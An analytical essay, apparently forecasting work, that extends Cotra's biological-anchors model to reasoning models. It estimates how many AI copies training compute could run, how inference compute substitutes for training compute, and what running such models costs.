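- If they let a smaller model do the same work, both costs fall, but training falls further. By Cotra's formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters costs a tenth as much to run and a sixty-third as much to train, so the ratio falls 6.3-fold.

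*Counting AGIs*, an online post that estimates how many copies of a human-level AI could run at first, mostly assumes equal savings in training and inference compute. It does so partly because Epoch AI found that developers do best when they split their compute about equally between the two, which gives them equal reason to make each more efficient.

The ratio depends heavily on that assumption. At 3x a year, the rate measured for language models, algorithms would improve about 59,000-fold between 2020 and 2030. If all of that improvement reduced the compute needed for training and none reduced the compute needed to run the model, the short-horizon ratio in 2030 would be about 540 copy-years, enough to staff a medium-sized company for a year.

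### Counting the copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky used the ratio to estimate how many copies of a human-level system could run. He supposed that the first such system would arrive around 2036 and concluded that the compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treated this number as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

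In a footnote, he assumed 1e30 FLOP to train the system and 1e14 FLOP/s to run it. At that rate, the compute used for training could run the system for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Karnofsky's running rate of 1e14 looks too low. He describes it as about a tenth of the framework's central estimate, which is true of Cotra's figure for the brain, but her figure for the model is 1e16, ten times higher. At that rate, the compute used in his training run would be enough to run about 3 million copies for a year. By his own comparisons, that is roughly the size of the American armed forces with their reserves, instead of a hundred times their size.

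He also chose a small training run, at about the 30th percentile of the short-horizon anchor, because he wanted an early arrival date. He notes, correctly, that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher number. At the medium-horizon median, the training compute is enough for 95 billion copy-years, even with the higher running rate.

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model in 2023, started from GPT-4 instead of the brain. In his calculation, as set out in *Counting AGIs*, OpenAI used about 3e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 over 115 days, so its chips delivered 3e18 FLOP/s. GPT-4 needs about 1e12 FLOP per token, so the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. If one worker's thinking, writing and speaking comes to about 10 tokens a second, the chips could run 300,000 copies at once. Running them for another 115 days would give about 94,000 copy-years.

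Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation of model. He assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last, so training would take 100 times as much compute, but running the model would take only ten times as much per token. Cotra's formula follows the same pattern, since the ratio of training compute to compute per token grows with the amount of training data.

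A larger example shows how much the assumed speed matters. Take a future run of 1e29 FLOP that lasts 1e7 seconds, again about 115 days. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a forward pass takes 1.5 FLOP per parameter, the backward pass triples the cost, and a longer horizon triples it again. Training then takes

3 × 3 × 1.5 × 20 × P² = 270 × P² FLOP

which makes P about 1.92e13 parameters and a forward pass about 2.89e13 FLOP. The chips deliver 1e22 FLOP/s, enough for 3.46e8 forward passes a second.

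The figure of 346 million copies assumes that each copy makes one forward pass, or one token, per second. That is about as fast as people type and much slower than they talk or read. At 4 tokens a second, the same chips would run 87 million copies, and at Davidson's 10 tokens a second they would run 35 million. At Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, they would run one million.

### A reasoning model in subjective time

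Suppose a reasoning model writes 100,000 tokens before it answers a question. At about 4 tokens per subjective second, that is 25,000 subjective seconds, or roughly seven hours of thought. The model might generate 100 tokens a second and finish in about 17 minutes of real time, but the subjective time is the same.

In Cotra's units, the long answer is therefore more thinking at the usual rate. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, it takes 2.5e20 FLOP, the same as seven hours of any other work. Attention raises the rate as the text gets longer, but her estimate of 1e16 is too imprecise for that to matter, so the claim about running rate still holds.

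The conversion from tokens to hours is rough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the answer would take nearly 17 hours of thought. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second, it would take less than three hours.

The running rate does not show whether seven hours is a long time for the task. If a person would also need seven hours, the model is working as the framework assumes. If a person would need ten minutes, the model is using about 40 times as much thought for the same result. This factor, m, is the model's subjective time divided by the time a competent person would take.

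The figures in the previous section allow rough guesses at m. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, which is 50 minutes of subjective time. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, so m is about 4. The later version wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem, which makes m about 8. If o3 wrote a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, as Ord guesses, m would be about 46. People do much of their thinking without words, so comparing word counts may be unfair to the models, but it gives an idea of the scale.

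Parallel attempts are harder to fit into the framework. Suppose a developer has the model attempt a problem 1,000 times, for 25,000 subjective seconds each, and keeps the best answer. The attempts total 2.5e7 subjective seconds, or about nine and a half months, but they aren't equivalent to thinking continuously for that long because no attempt builds on any other.

The forecaster could treat the whole arrangement as one system that runs at 1e19 FLOP per subjective second, a thousand times Cotra's rate. Or the forecaster could treat it as a team of 1,000 copies that each work for seven hours. That keeps the rate at 1e16, but Cotra pictured each copy doing useful work, and these 1,000 copies together produce one person's output, so any estimate of the workforce should count them as one worker. The simplest option is to include the extra attempts in m and leave the running rate unchanged.

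### Whether training fixes ability

Reasoning models do threaten the claim that training fixes what a model can do. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart on which the same model scored higher in a mathematics competition as it used more compute per problem. If that holds for economically important work, there is no single answer to how much training a transformative model needs, because the answer depends on how long the model is allowed to think. The training requirement becomes a function of m:

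R(m) ≤ A(Y) × D(Y) × S(Y)

If R(m) falls as m rises, a model that does a job with 100 times a person's thinking will become affordable before one that does it with the same amount as a person. The single date in Cotra's forecast then becomes a series of dates, starting with the most expensive way of running the model.

The claim holds up better when limited to cases where m is well above 1 and the extra thinking lets the model do things it otherwise could not. Cotra based the running rate on the brain, and a brain given a seven-hour task also runs for seven hours, so the framework already covers a model that thinks for as long as a person would. People also do better work with more time, and we don't say their abilities have changed because an exam was longer. If the gains from longer thinking stop early, R(m) will hardly fall and Cotra's single number will be close enough.

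"Fixed" still allowed a copy to learn after training. Cotra expected a transformative model to keep learning new skills, and a copy that spends three months learning a job uses three months of compute. Her 2020 plan to train models on the conclusions of their own long reasoning would bring m back towards 1.

### Whether there would be enough copies

If each task takes m times as much thinking as a person would need, then m copy-years produce one worker-year:

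worker-years = copy-years / m

*Counting AGIs* includes an equivalent correction, called capabilities per token. A value of 0.001 means the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, which corresponds to an m of 1,000. The post's printed formula divides the population by this value, which would make a less efficient model more numerous. Under the post's own definition, the formula has to multiply by it instead.

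Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if developers raise inference compute 100-fold, the chips that trained a new model can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. He adds that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed.

Whether that leaves too few workers depends on how m compares with the training-to-running ratio. *Counting AGIs* gives a useful benchmark. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce. For the training compute to supply that many workers for a year, m can be at most

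- 95 for the genome anchor
- about 950 for the medium-horizon network
- about 3 million for the long-horizon network.

The short-horizon network falls short even when m is 1, because 32 million copy-years would increase the workforce by only about a quarter. When m is 46, it would supply about 700,000 workers. Running costs therefore matter most if transformative AI needs little training, and hardly matter if it needs long-horizon training. This is awkward for forecasts of short timelines, because the assumptions that make training affordable soonest also give the smallest workforce.

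The problem is less severe because the value of m that matters is an average, and a developer can limit how much thinking the model does on each task. Ord notes that a model might use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the compute needed for everything the model does. If 1% of working time went to problems with an m of 1,000 and the rest had an m of 1, the average would be about 11.

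The developer also has more chips than the final training run used. If the run took only 10% of its compute, it would have ten times as much compute for running copies as it used for the run. It could also rent more. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that the developer could outbid every other customer for cloud computing, because it alone could turn compute directly into skilled labour, and that we should therefore estimate how many copies could run on most of the world's chips. The post's authors reply that long-term contracts would tie up some of that compute and that it isn't obvious how fast the developer could expand.

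The commenter's argument works only if each copy earns more than it costs, which depends on the price of compute. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a copy that would have cost $360 an hour in 2020 would cost about $5.60 an hour in 2035 and about 35 cents in 2045. With an m of 46, an hour's worth of human work would still cost about $260 in 2035, more than most employers would pay a person, and about $16 in 2045. Cheaper algorithms would lower all of these figures. Even with enough chips for 100 million workers, a company would not benefit from running them if it lost money on each one. Ord expects that the first human-level systems could cost more than human labour for a time. Governments and safety researchers could then study these systems before they had much effect on the economy, and there would be no profits to spend on more copies.

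Davidson foresaw such a period in a footnote to his 2023 report, which *Counting AGIs* quotes. He wrote that AI would at some point be able to perform every task with a huge amount of running compute, and that the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one because it would be so expensive.

Commenters on the post disagree about how long the period would last. Another commenter expects the first transformative system to need every available trick, including enormous amounts of inference. A third accepts that this may be true of the first system but thinks the inefficiency would last only hours or days, because the system could find the obvious improvements itself. The second commenter doubts this, because a setup that uses all of a lab's compute might amount to one Einstein, who would perhaps make the lab's research 1.2 times faster.

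The doubt seems reasonable for the first few days, since the more expensive the system is, the fewer copies there are to work on making it cheaper. It is less convincing over a few years, because human engineers would be working on the same problem, and a system that could already do the job would be proof that a cheaper one was worth building.

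## When inference compute substitutes for training compute

How far R(m) falls when a model thinks for longer depends on the exchange rate, which is how many times more inference compute makes up for a given cut in training compute at equal performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with t times less compute, and the model then needs g times as much inference compute per task to do equally well. Over a limited range, the two are roughly related by

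log g = k × log t

where k measures how expensive the substitution is. If k is 1, a tenfold cut in training costs ten times as much inference. If k is 1.5, it costs about 32 times as much.

For a single task, adding inference compute can take less compute than adding training compute, even if inference has to grow by a much larger factor, because training takes so much more compute than one use of the model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-3. Training it took 3e23 FLOP and producing one token takes about 3e11, so training used as much compute as producing about a trillion tokens.

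The extra inference is needed for every task, however. If a tenfold cut in training compute requires 15 times as much inference, the developer saves 90% of the training compute and adds 14 times the original inference compute. That reduces the total only if the original inference would have used less than 0.9/14, or about 6%, of the original training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model the size of GPT-3 serving 300 million people a day would use about ten times as much compute on inference in a year as it had on training. So the trade suits a developer who wants one or a few impressive results, but not one with millions of customers, and Cotra's transformative model would have to be very widely used.

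### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. This helps on problems that break into steps, provided the model makes few mistakes or corrects them. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish a 100-step argument correctly only 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes models more accurate at each step and better at catching their mistakes, which is why reasoning models benefit from long chains that would not have helped earlier models.

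Another method is to have the model attempt the problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts contain a correct answer 63% of the time and five hundred contain one 99% of the time. Someone still has to identify the correct answer, which takes almost no effort when a program can test each one, as with computer code or a formal proof. When nobody can check the answers, the usual fallback is to choose the most common one. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer 5% of the time, extra attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong answer.

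Villalobos and Atkinson compare the two situations using results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs. When AlphaCode could submit every program it wrote and needed only one to succeed, extra attempts kept helping, and six orders of magnitude more inference could replace about three of training. When it could submit only ten, the gains levelled off because the filter that selected them didn't always choose correct programs, and 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference replaced one of training. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the first result, which extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. In a set of easier mathematics problems, the gains levelled off even with unlimited submissions. They also expect few economically important tasks to be so easy to check, and name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

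Search uses compute on unfinished answers as well as finished ones. In Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, the network suggests moves and the program explores the positions that follow, concentrating on the promising ones. Each position it examines is called a node and requires one run of the network. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 technique, applies a similar search to a language model's partial lines of reasoning. Its accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of nodes doubles. Search needs a way to judge whether an unfinished answer is promising, which is much easier for a board game than for a business plan.

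### From Hex to o1

The best-known exchange rate between training and inference compute began as a side experiment in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones was studying how much compute it takes to learn Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. Another program could already play perfectly on boards of those sizes, so he could rate every snapshot by its distance from perfect play.

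During training, every network had searched 64 nodes per move. At the suggestion of the physicist Jared Kaplan, Jones took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9×9 board and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the compute used in play by a factor of about 15 and keep the same rating, until the search was down to a single node.

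This surprised him, since he had thought compute during play was much cheaper than compute during training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, the amount of inference needed to make up for less training varied with the standard of play. For weak players, making up for a tenfold cut in training took about 40 times as much inference. Near perfect play, it took only about five times as much, because bigger networks could not reach that level without more search. At perfect play, only one combination of training and search worked, so there was no trade-off between them.

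Language models brought the idea closer to practical use. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) tested it on mathematics problems. On problems where a small model already had some success, extra inference could make it outperform a model 14 times larger for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, spending the compute on more pretraining worked better.

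A month later OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME problems, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but each covers about a factor of 100. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the second chart as showing that accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. He finds that fairly typical of reasoning-heavy tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at almost the same rate on another set of AIME problems.

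The chart doesn't show that o1's reasoning is any better than repeated sampling. Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that the results of repeated sampling also look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis over the range where most of the gains occur. He guesses that o1 does better, since otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

In the two o1 charts, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only about half as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, so tripling inference compute raises the score about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. By contrast, making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining compute takes at least 15 times as much inference compute.

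Ord combines the two rates to estimate how much more inference or reinforcement learning would match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next. He takes the inference equivalent to be 1,000-fold, a round number, which makes the reinforcement-learning equivalent a million-fold. At Jones's rate, 100 times the training is worth 15 × 15 = 225 times the inference, and the reinforcement-learning equivalent falls to about 50,000-fold, which is still enormous but a twentieth of Ord's figure. A forecaster who adds pretraining and reinforcement-learning FLOP into one total therefore needs to know which of the two the extra inference would replace.

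### Measurements on current models

Some of the largest recent tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varies the number of tokens a model may use on a task. When the model's working text grows too long, the model can condense it and continue. It can also submit more than one answer, either without feedback or after feedback that the last one was wrong.

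Larger token budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and command-line work (TerminalBench). AISI found that about 8% of its own narrow cybersecurity tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models improved further with budgets above 100 million tokens. In software engineering, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. Some of the tests that allow repeated submissions rely on a checker that a model might not have in real work.

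More spending doesn't help on every task, even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes finished runs and counts what the model had achieved by the time it reached each lower budget, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, in which the model investigates an attack from a company's records, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some of the runs it beat. Checkable answers may again explain the difference. In a hacking challenge, finding the hidden text confirms that the break-in worked, but an investigation provides no such signal when the model has read the wrong records.

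None of these tests gives an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because measuring one requires comparing models with different amounts of training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, groups published models by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use. To reach 70% on GPQA diamond, one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. He describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts give about 1.16, or 14-fold, which is close to Jones's 15-fold for Hex.

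Some of the agreement must be luck, because Jones counted computation and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, which take less computation in a smaller model. The groups also mix models from different developers and years. If the models with more training are also newer, better algorithms will explain part of their advantage, and the comparison will make training compute look harder to replace than it is.

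A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of customer-service agents. Longer thinking may therefore be least able to make up for less training compute on hard tasks.

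| Task | Extra inference that replaces a tenfold cut in training | How far the substitution goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, weak play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 40x | About 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference |
| Hex, 9×9 board (Jones) | 15x | Down to a one-node search |
| Hex, near-perfect play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 5x | Disappears at perfect play |
| AlphaCode, ten submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 28x | About 1 order of magnitude of training |
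| AlphaCode, unlimited submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 100x | About 3 orders of magnitude of training, extrapolated |
| GPQA diamond (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14x, counted in tokens | Scores level off at high token use |

Unlimited submissions have the worst exchange rate in the table, but the tradeoff extends by far the furthest. A checker that takes little compute lets the developer keep adding attempts long after other methods have stopped working, though it doesn't make each extra attempt more valuable than it would be in Hex.

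### How much of the recent gain is inference

If reasoning models owe most of their improvement to longer thinking, developers have to spend compute on that improvement every time a model is used. Ord tries to estimate how much of the improvement comes from longer thinking in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes is the model it was built from. For each test, he draws a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts and uses it to estimate the score at the older model's token count. He attributes any gain over the older model at that token count to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

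| Test | Gain at equal tokens (percentage points) | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers.

Epoch AI had used the same two models to estimate a roughly even split between reasoning training and longer thinking. It credited training with all of the newer model's gain over the older one when extended thinking was off. But even then the newer model wrote two to three times as much, and Ord counts the benefit of that extra writing as inference. His method is better for measuring the compute each answer uses. He acknowledges that a straight line can't be right close to 0% or 100%, but finds that any reasonable curve still gives longer thinking the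 larger share.

Attributing the second gain to "inference" is partly an accounting choice, because the gain required both the training and the extra tokens. The older model could not have gained those 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because it had never learned to use so much text. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made the longer chains of reasoning possible. His division is still useful for analyzing costs, since a user who turns off the long thinking loses the 28 points, but it is a poor way to estimate what would have happened without the training.

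Ord's calculation also covers only the step from an ordinary model to a first reasoning model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the later growth in token use comes from models taking on longer tasks. Inference compute substitutes for training compute only when m, the model's thinking time relative to a person's, rises. Longer tasks need not raise m, because a person would also need more time for them.

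The author suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came at a constant fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the charts in the post illustrate the idea with invented data. A commenter suggests testing the idea by checking whether the cost of inference has been doubling faster than the length of task that models can complete.

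The number of tokens that successive models need for the same score also bears on the dispute. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Ord's own comparisons show a similar pattern. For the same score, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5.

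The other is what successive models can do within a fixed budget. AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens and measures the length of cybersecurity tasks it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above the previous trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which take a person up to 12 hours. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that models from each half-year tend to score higher than their predecessors with the same number of tokens.

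Longer thinking alone can't easily explain these results, though it may have contributed. Newer models may use more tokens than older ones within the 2.5-million-token limit. A larger model also does more computation per token, so inference compute can increase even when the number of tokens stays the same.

Ord seems to be right that most of the gain in the first reasoning models depended on extra thinking at every use. His account is less convincing for later models, which have improved a great deal without needing more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a fixed budget increasingly understates what the newest models can do, so these models also have more to gain from extra tokens.

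It is still unknown how much of the improvement at equal tokens comes from reinforcement learning, because each public release also changes the pretraining, the data and the algorithms, and only the developers can vary one at a time. For Cotra's formula, the distinction between training and inference matters more than reinforcement learning's share. The framework can already count an improvement at the same inference compute in A(Y) or in the supply of training FLOP. It needs an addition only for improvements that take more inference compute for the same work.

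### The training requirement as a curve

With an exchange rate, the training requirement becomes a curve instead of a number. Let g be the inference compute the model uses on a task, divided by what Cotra's model would use if it thought at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for as long as a competent person needs. Then

R(g) = R(1) × g^(−1/k)

where R(1) is Cotra's original requirement. At Jones's rate, k is log10(15), or about 1.18, so the exponent is about −0.85. A hundred times as much inference saves 2/1.18, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude of training, which is a factor of 50. The short-horizon network's median of 1e31 FLOP falls to about 2e29.

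| Inference compute per task (g) | Training requirement (FLOP) | Worker-years that the same compute would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e31 | 32 million |
| 10 | 1.4e30 | 450,000 |
| 100 | 2e29 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 2.8e28 | 89 |

The systems in every row can do the same work. The last column divides the training compute by the compute needed to do one person's work for a year. It falls much faster than the training requirement because each step down the table both reduces the training compute and increases the compute each worker needs. At 100 times the inference, the training run uses 50 times less compute, and that amount of compute supports a workforce 5,000 times smaller. This is the kind of early shortage that Davidson foresaw.

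The tradeoff also extends to training compute above Cotra's number. A developer can train a small model on more data than would be best for training alone. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that this cuts inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude in exchange for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. Companies with many users have been moving in that direction. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would be best for training alone.

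The tradeoff also has an upper limit. In Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson could trade at most about 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute for training compute, which is less than a hundredfold increase. Stopping at 1.6 would leave the short-horizon requirement at about 4e29 FLOP. They thought developers could save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute by combining methods, though usually less than the separate savings would suggest, because methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. The bottom row of the table requires a saving of about 2.6 orders of magnitude, close to the limit of what they considered possible without an easy way to check answers.

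The exact rate of substitution matters much less than whether substitution works at all for the jobs that would make a model transformative. At the 28-fold rate from AlphaCode with ten submissions, a hundred times as much inference reduces a training requirement of 1e31 FLOP to about 4e29, and at the 100-fold rate to 1e30. The whole range is a factor of five, while the medians for the short-horizon and medium-horizon networks differ by a factor of 3,000.

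There is little evidence that inference compute can substitute for training compute on tasks with slow feedback. Hex, programming contests and science questions all have answers that can be checked at once. When a task's result takes a year to appear, a developer has no quick way to choose among a thousand attempts. Slow feedback is also one of the main things that lengthen Cotra's effective horizon. If substitution depends on quick checking, it will work best on tasks that already needed relatively little training, and a large reduction is least likely for the long-horizon network's 1e38 FLOP. A model that could accurately predict long-run results would remove the need to wait for them, but it would first have to learn to make those predictions.

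A smaller model also uses less compute per token. By Cotra's formula, cutting training compute 50-fold leaves a model with about a ninth of the parameters, which uses about 1.1e15 FLOP per subjective second instead of 1e16. A hundred times the larger model's inference compute then allows the smaller model nearly 900 times as much thinking as a person would do, or about 13 million tokens for a one-hour task.

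The difference between counting tokens and counting computation matters when a forecaster uses either exchange rate. Jones's 15-fold figure measures computation, so it already reflects that a smaller network takes less computation to run. Ruiloba Portilla's 14-fold figure leaves this out because it counts tokens. If a tenfold cut in training compute makes a model about three times smaller, as it would when developers scale parameters and data equally, 14 times as many tokens take only four or five times as much computation. On that assumption, replacing training compute takes far less additional inference compute on GPQA than in Hex.

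Token counts depend on what the experimenter includes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives each agent 100 million tokens per problem, counts stored text every time the agent rereads it, although rereading takes much less computation than writing. The paper argues that, on a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. Such counts are good enough for estimating how quickly performance rises with tokens, but placing a model on the curve of R(g) requires the actual FLOP used on each task.

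## What it costs to run reasoning models

With an exchange rate, a forecaster can work out how much extra inference a smaller training run would require. Whether the model is then still cheap to run depends on what the inference costs, and the price of a token is only part of that. If failed attempts are easy to spot and a retry has the same chance of success, then

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

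total spending = cost per completed task × number of tasks completed

The number of tokens a model uses and the price per token can move in different directions. In the FrontierMath comparison from the previous section, GPT-5.2 reached the same score as o4-mini with about a ninth of the output tokens. But its tokens were more expensive, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

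The cost of a solution also depends on how often the agent succeeds. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent solved one task 47% of the time when it did little thinking and had only the original bug report, so a solution would take about two attempts on average. With more thinking or clearer instructions, the agent succeeded about 99% of the time.

### Token prices

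The price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

The two studies hold quality constant in different ways. In the Epoch AI study, Cottier and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a chosen benchmark score. That minimum price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how prices changed across the whole market for models of equal capability. A single cheap new model can set a new minimum price but has much less effect on Zhu's estimate.

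The average list price of the models in Zhu's data rose slightly, but the price of capability fell because developers kept releasing better models at similar prices. Half of that drop came in February and September 2025, when releases included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. The price of capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

Both results depend on benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. A leak makes newer models look better than they are, so the price of capability appears to fall faster than it does. Zhu found possible signs of leaks in six benchmarks, and estimates that the price falls by 29% to 59% a year, depending on whether those benchmarks are included and how the analysis handles measurement error. Epoch AI now considers its earlier study poor evidence on current costs, partly because of possible leaks and partly because the study doesn't account for reasoning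 models.

List prices also include the developer's profit. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its revenue was 6.8 times its serving costs, up from 1.1 times a year earlier. Computing a token may therefore have become much cheaper while its list price stayed about the same.

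### The cost of a fixed score

For reasoning models, the cost of a whole task is more informative than the price of a token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

log(benchmark cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

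where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)) and c is the rate at which the cost changes when the score stays the same. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. Software engineering gave a similar average, but from only 19 models.

This rate applies only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Selecting these models favours a faster trend, and the fall across all models was only about half as large. Costs also fell much faster for abilities that models had gained recently. On GPQA diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

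Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open models, which leave less room for profit because anyone can host them, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in price was about 3x a year. A well-known estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining is also about 3x a year. If both are right, algorithms are reducing training and running costs at about the same rate, so the ratio of training to running costs isn't shrinking. This is only a rough check, because both rates are uncertain and they cover different years.

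The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The newest models were often larger and produced more output. About half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run, but the share was much smaller on mathematics and software engineering.

OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues report that o3's high-compute setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the cost of matching that result fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would be $300 to $600 per task after one year and $30 to $120 after two. A newer model attempting harder tasks could still cost $3,000 or more per task.

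According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman (2026), in later work at Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of completing tasks across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that it had fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Zhu's data on completed tasks do not establish a fall in cost, but they are too limited to rule one out. The token counts come from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

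### The cost of an hour's work

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart from METR to examine whether AI is getting more expensive relative to people as it takes on harder work, which a fixed benchmark can't show. The chart shows how the length of software task an agent can complete half the time increases with spending. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, so longer tasks don't raise the hourly rate just by being longer.

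A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each was cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $40 an hour for o3. They cost far more on tasks near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, a 24-fold increase for a task less than three times as long. If the price per token was the same, the model's thinking time relative to a person's (m) rose about ninefold.

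Even these hourly rates leave out the cost of failure. At $350 an hour, an o3 attempt with a 50% chance of failing cost about $525. If someone could recognise the failures and retry with the same odds, a completed task would cost $1,050 on average, or $700 for each hour of human work. The cost could be higher because a task that fails once may well fail again.

Ord found that agents capable of longer tasks generally cost more per hour, and took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising over time. But the sample is small, and he didn't plot cost against release date. METR's prices for the OpenAI models also appear to be estimates, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. That would bring o3 close to or below the human rate, so the chart is better evidence of how steeply one model's costs rise near its limit than of whether AI has become more expensive than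 people.

### Whether the burden lasts

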